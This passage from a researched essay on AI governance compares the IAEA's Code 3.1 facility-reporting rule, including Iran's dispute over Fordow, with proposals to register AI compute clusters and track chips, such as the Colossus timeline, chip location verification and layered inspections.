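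Slower construction would leave more time to detect new datacenters, but satellite images of building sites can't reveal a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that deterrence requires rivals to communicate their red lines clearly, such as a ban on training a model with a certain level of hacking ability, and to be able to monitor compliance. It also says that AI projects must be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to see their progress and sabotage them. Governments may also be too slow to prepare the means of sabotage.

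*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to superintelligence research, judges the proposal unlikely to be effective or stable as it stands. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely with or without a doctrine. They may be right, which would make measures to stabilise such a standoff more important. The most useful of these would give rivals more time and better evidence.

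### The IAEA's rule on new facilities

Rules can gain time by requiring owners to report a facility before outsiders could see it. The IAEA's rule is Code 3.1, part of the detailed arrangements that accompany a state's inspection agreement. It specifies when a state must provide design information, which covers a facility's purpose, layout and capacity.

The original version of Code 3.1, from the 1970s, normally required states to provide design information at least 180 days before a facility first received nuclear material. A state could therefore legally build for years and report the plant only when it was almost finished. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA's board changed the rule. The modified Code 3.1 requires preliminary design information as soon as a government decides to build a facility or authorises its construction. Inspectors can then visit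 during construction and compare the building with the plans.

The change makes a report due years earlier for a plant like Fordow, which began enriching uranium in December 2011. The old rule would have required a report by about the middle of that year, while the modified rule required it no later than 2007, and perhaps earlier.

Iran and the IAEA disagreed about which version applied. Iran had accepted the modified code in 2003. In March 2007, after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the agency that it was going back to the old version. The agency replied that a state cannot change the arrangement alone. When Fordow became public in September 2009, Iran argued that it had started the plant in the second half of 2007, under the old rule, and had therefore reported it well ahead of time. The agency considered the report about two years late.

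The start date mattered because Iran still accepted the modified rule until March 2007. If it had decided to build the plant before then, it had broken the rule even by its own account. Satellite images of earlier work could not settle when Iran made that decision, because they did not show what it meant to put in the tunnels. In November 2009 the IAEA's board urged Iran to suspend construction, but Iran continued. It agreed to apply the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped applying it in February 2021.

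A 180-day notice rule gave almost no useful warning of a nuclear plant like Fordow, but it would have almost doubled the warning time for xAI's Colossus cluster. If the arrival of the first chips is treated like the arrival of nuclear material, xAI would have had to report Colossus by about 5 January 2024, some 110 days before the first visible work. That would have increased the time from first warning to the full 100,000-chip cluster from 131 days to about 240.

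Such a rule could also have worked in practice. Memphis officials negotiated privately with xAI for months before the announcement, so the company could have reported its plans well before there was a building site to photograph.

### Registering clusters and tracking chips

The United States briefly had a weaker rule. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the location and total computing power of any very large cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. The provisional threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at the precision normally used for training. The order set no notice period before construction, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

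Proposals for international agreements go much further. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have governments register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and move the chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor. A cluster of that size draws about 16 kW, too little for a satellite search to detect, so enforcing the limit would depend on knowing who has the chips.

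*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains how that could work. Inspectors first use owners' declarations, visits to datacenters and records from chip factories to establish where the chips are. They then make sure the chips stay there. The simplest method uses people and security cameras and could start immediately, if governments let inspectors in. A more advanced method would have each chip exchange signals with servers around the world. The time a signal takes limits how far the chip can be from the server. Each chip would need a secret key to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so current chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

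Scher and Thiergart give three reasons for tracking chips rather than searching for hidden datacenters. The first is that developers may not need one large site. Researchers are getting better at training a model across several distant clusters, so twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each might replace one with 100,000. Each smaller site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That is below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to be useful.

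Their second reason is that most datacenters have nothing to do with AI. Ordinary computing accounted for more than 80% of datacenter power use when they wrote, and some sites run secret government networks that no state would willingly open to foreigners. An inspector in any of these buildings would end up looking for AI chips anyway. The third is that only a few companies can make advanced chips, in fewer than 20 factories, so production is much easier to watch than construction worldwide.

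Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring both datacenters and chips. They think datacenter monitoring may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less able than governments to hide a site. For agreements between rival states, they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

Chip tracking would also give regulators earlier notice. For Horinger, Epoch AI assumed four months between the sale of a chip and its first use. A regulator that knew of the sale would gain those four months, about as long as Colossus took to build. But it would have to check where the chips went, since Musk had some that were reserved for Tesla sent to xAI instead.

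The main weakness is that no register can include the million or so existing chips without a traceable owner until someone finds them. Over time, smaller clusters also need to be tracked. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

Other work focuses on what happens once inspectors have access. In a 2023 review, Baker recommends building an incomplete inspection system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Governments would then respond faster in a crisis because they would not have to negotiate the right to inspect. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, so a cheat who defeated one would still face the others. One layer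 is security built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Many of the devices do not exist yet.

Inspectors would still need to compare declarations with the building. FAS concludes from its case studies that permits and company timelines are too unreliable to use alone, and suggests satellite images as one of several checks on a future agreement.

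### When an owner does not report

A duty to report a site gives no early warning if the site's owner ignores that duty. Syria never declared Al Kibar, and the modified Code 3.1 did not help outsiders find it.

A registration rule makes a site easier to interpret once someone has found it. A government that discovers a large foreign cluster would only need to establish that the building contains enough AI chips to require registration and that nobody registered them. It wouldn't have to work out what the owner is training, which photographs can't show. That could take weeks off the time to interpret the site, even if finding it took just as long. The rule would also reduce the risk of attacking a harmless datacenter, because honest owners would have had an easy way to identify themselves.

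A failure to register is stronger evidence of intent when the threshold is high. An owner of 100,000 unregistered chips almost certainly chose not to register them. With a threshold of 16 chips, many of the unregistered clusters would belong to universities and small companies that had missed a deadline, and inspectors would have to spend time ruling them out.
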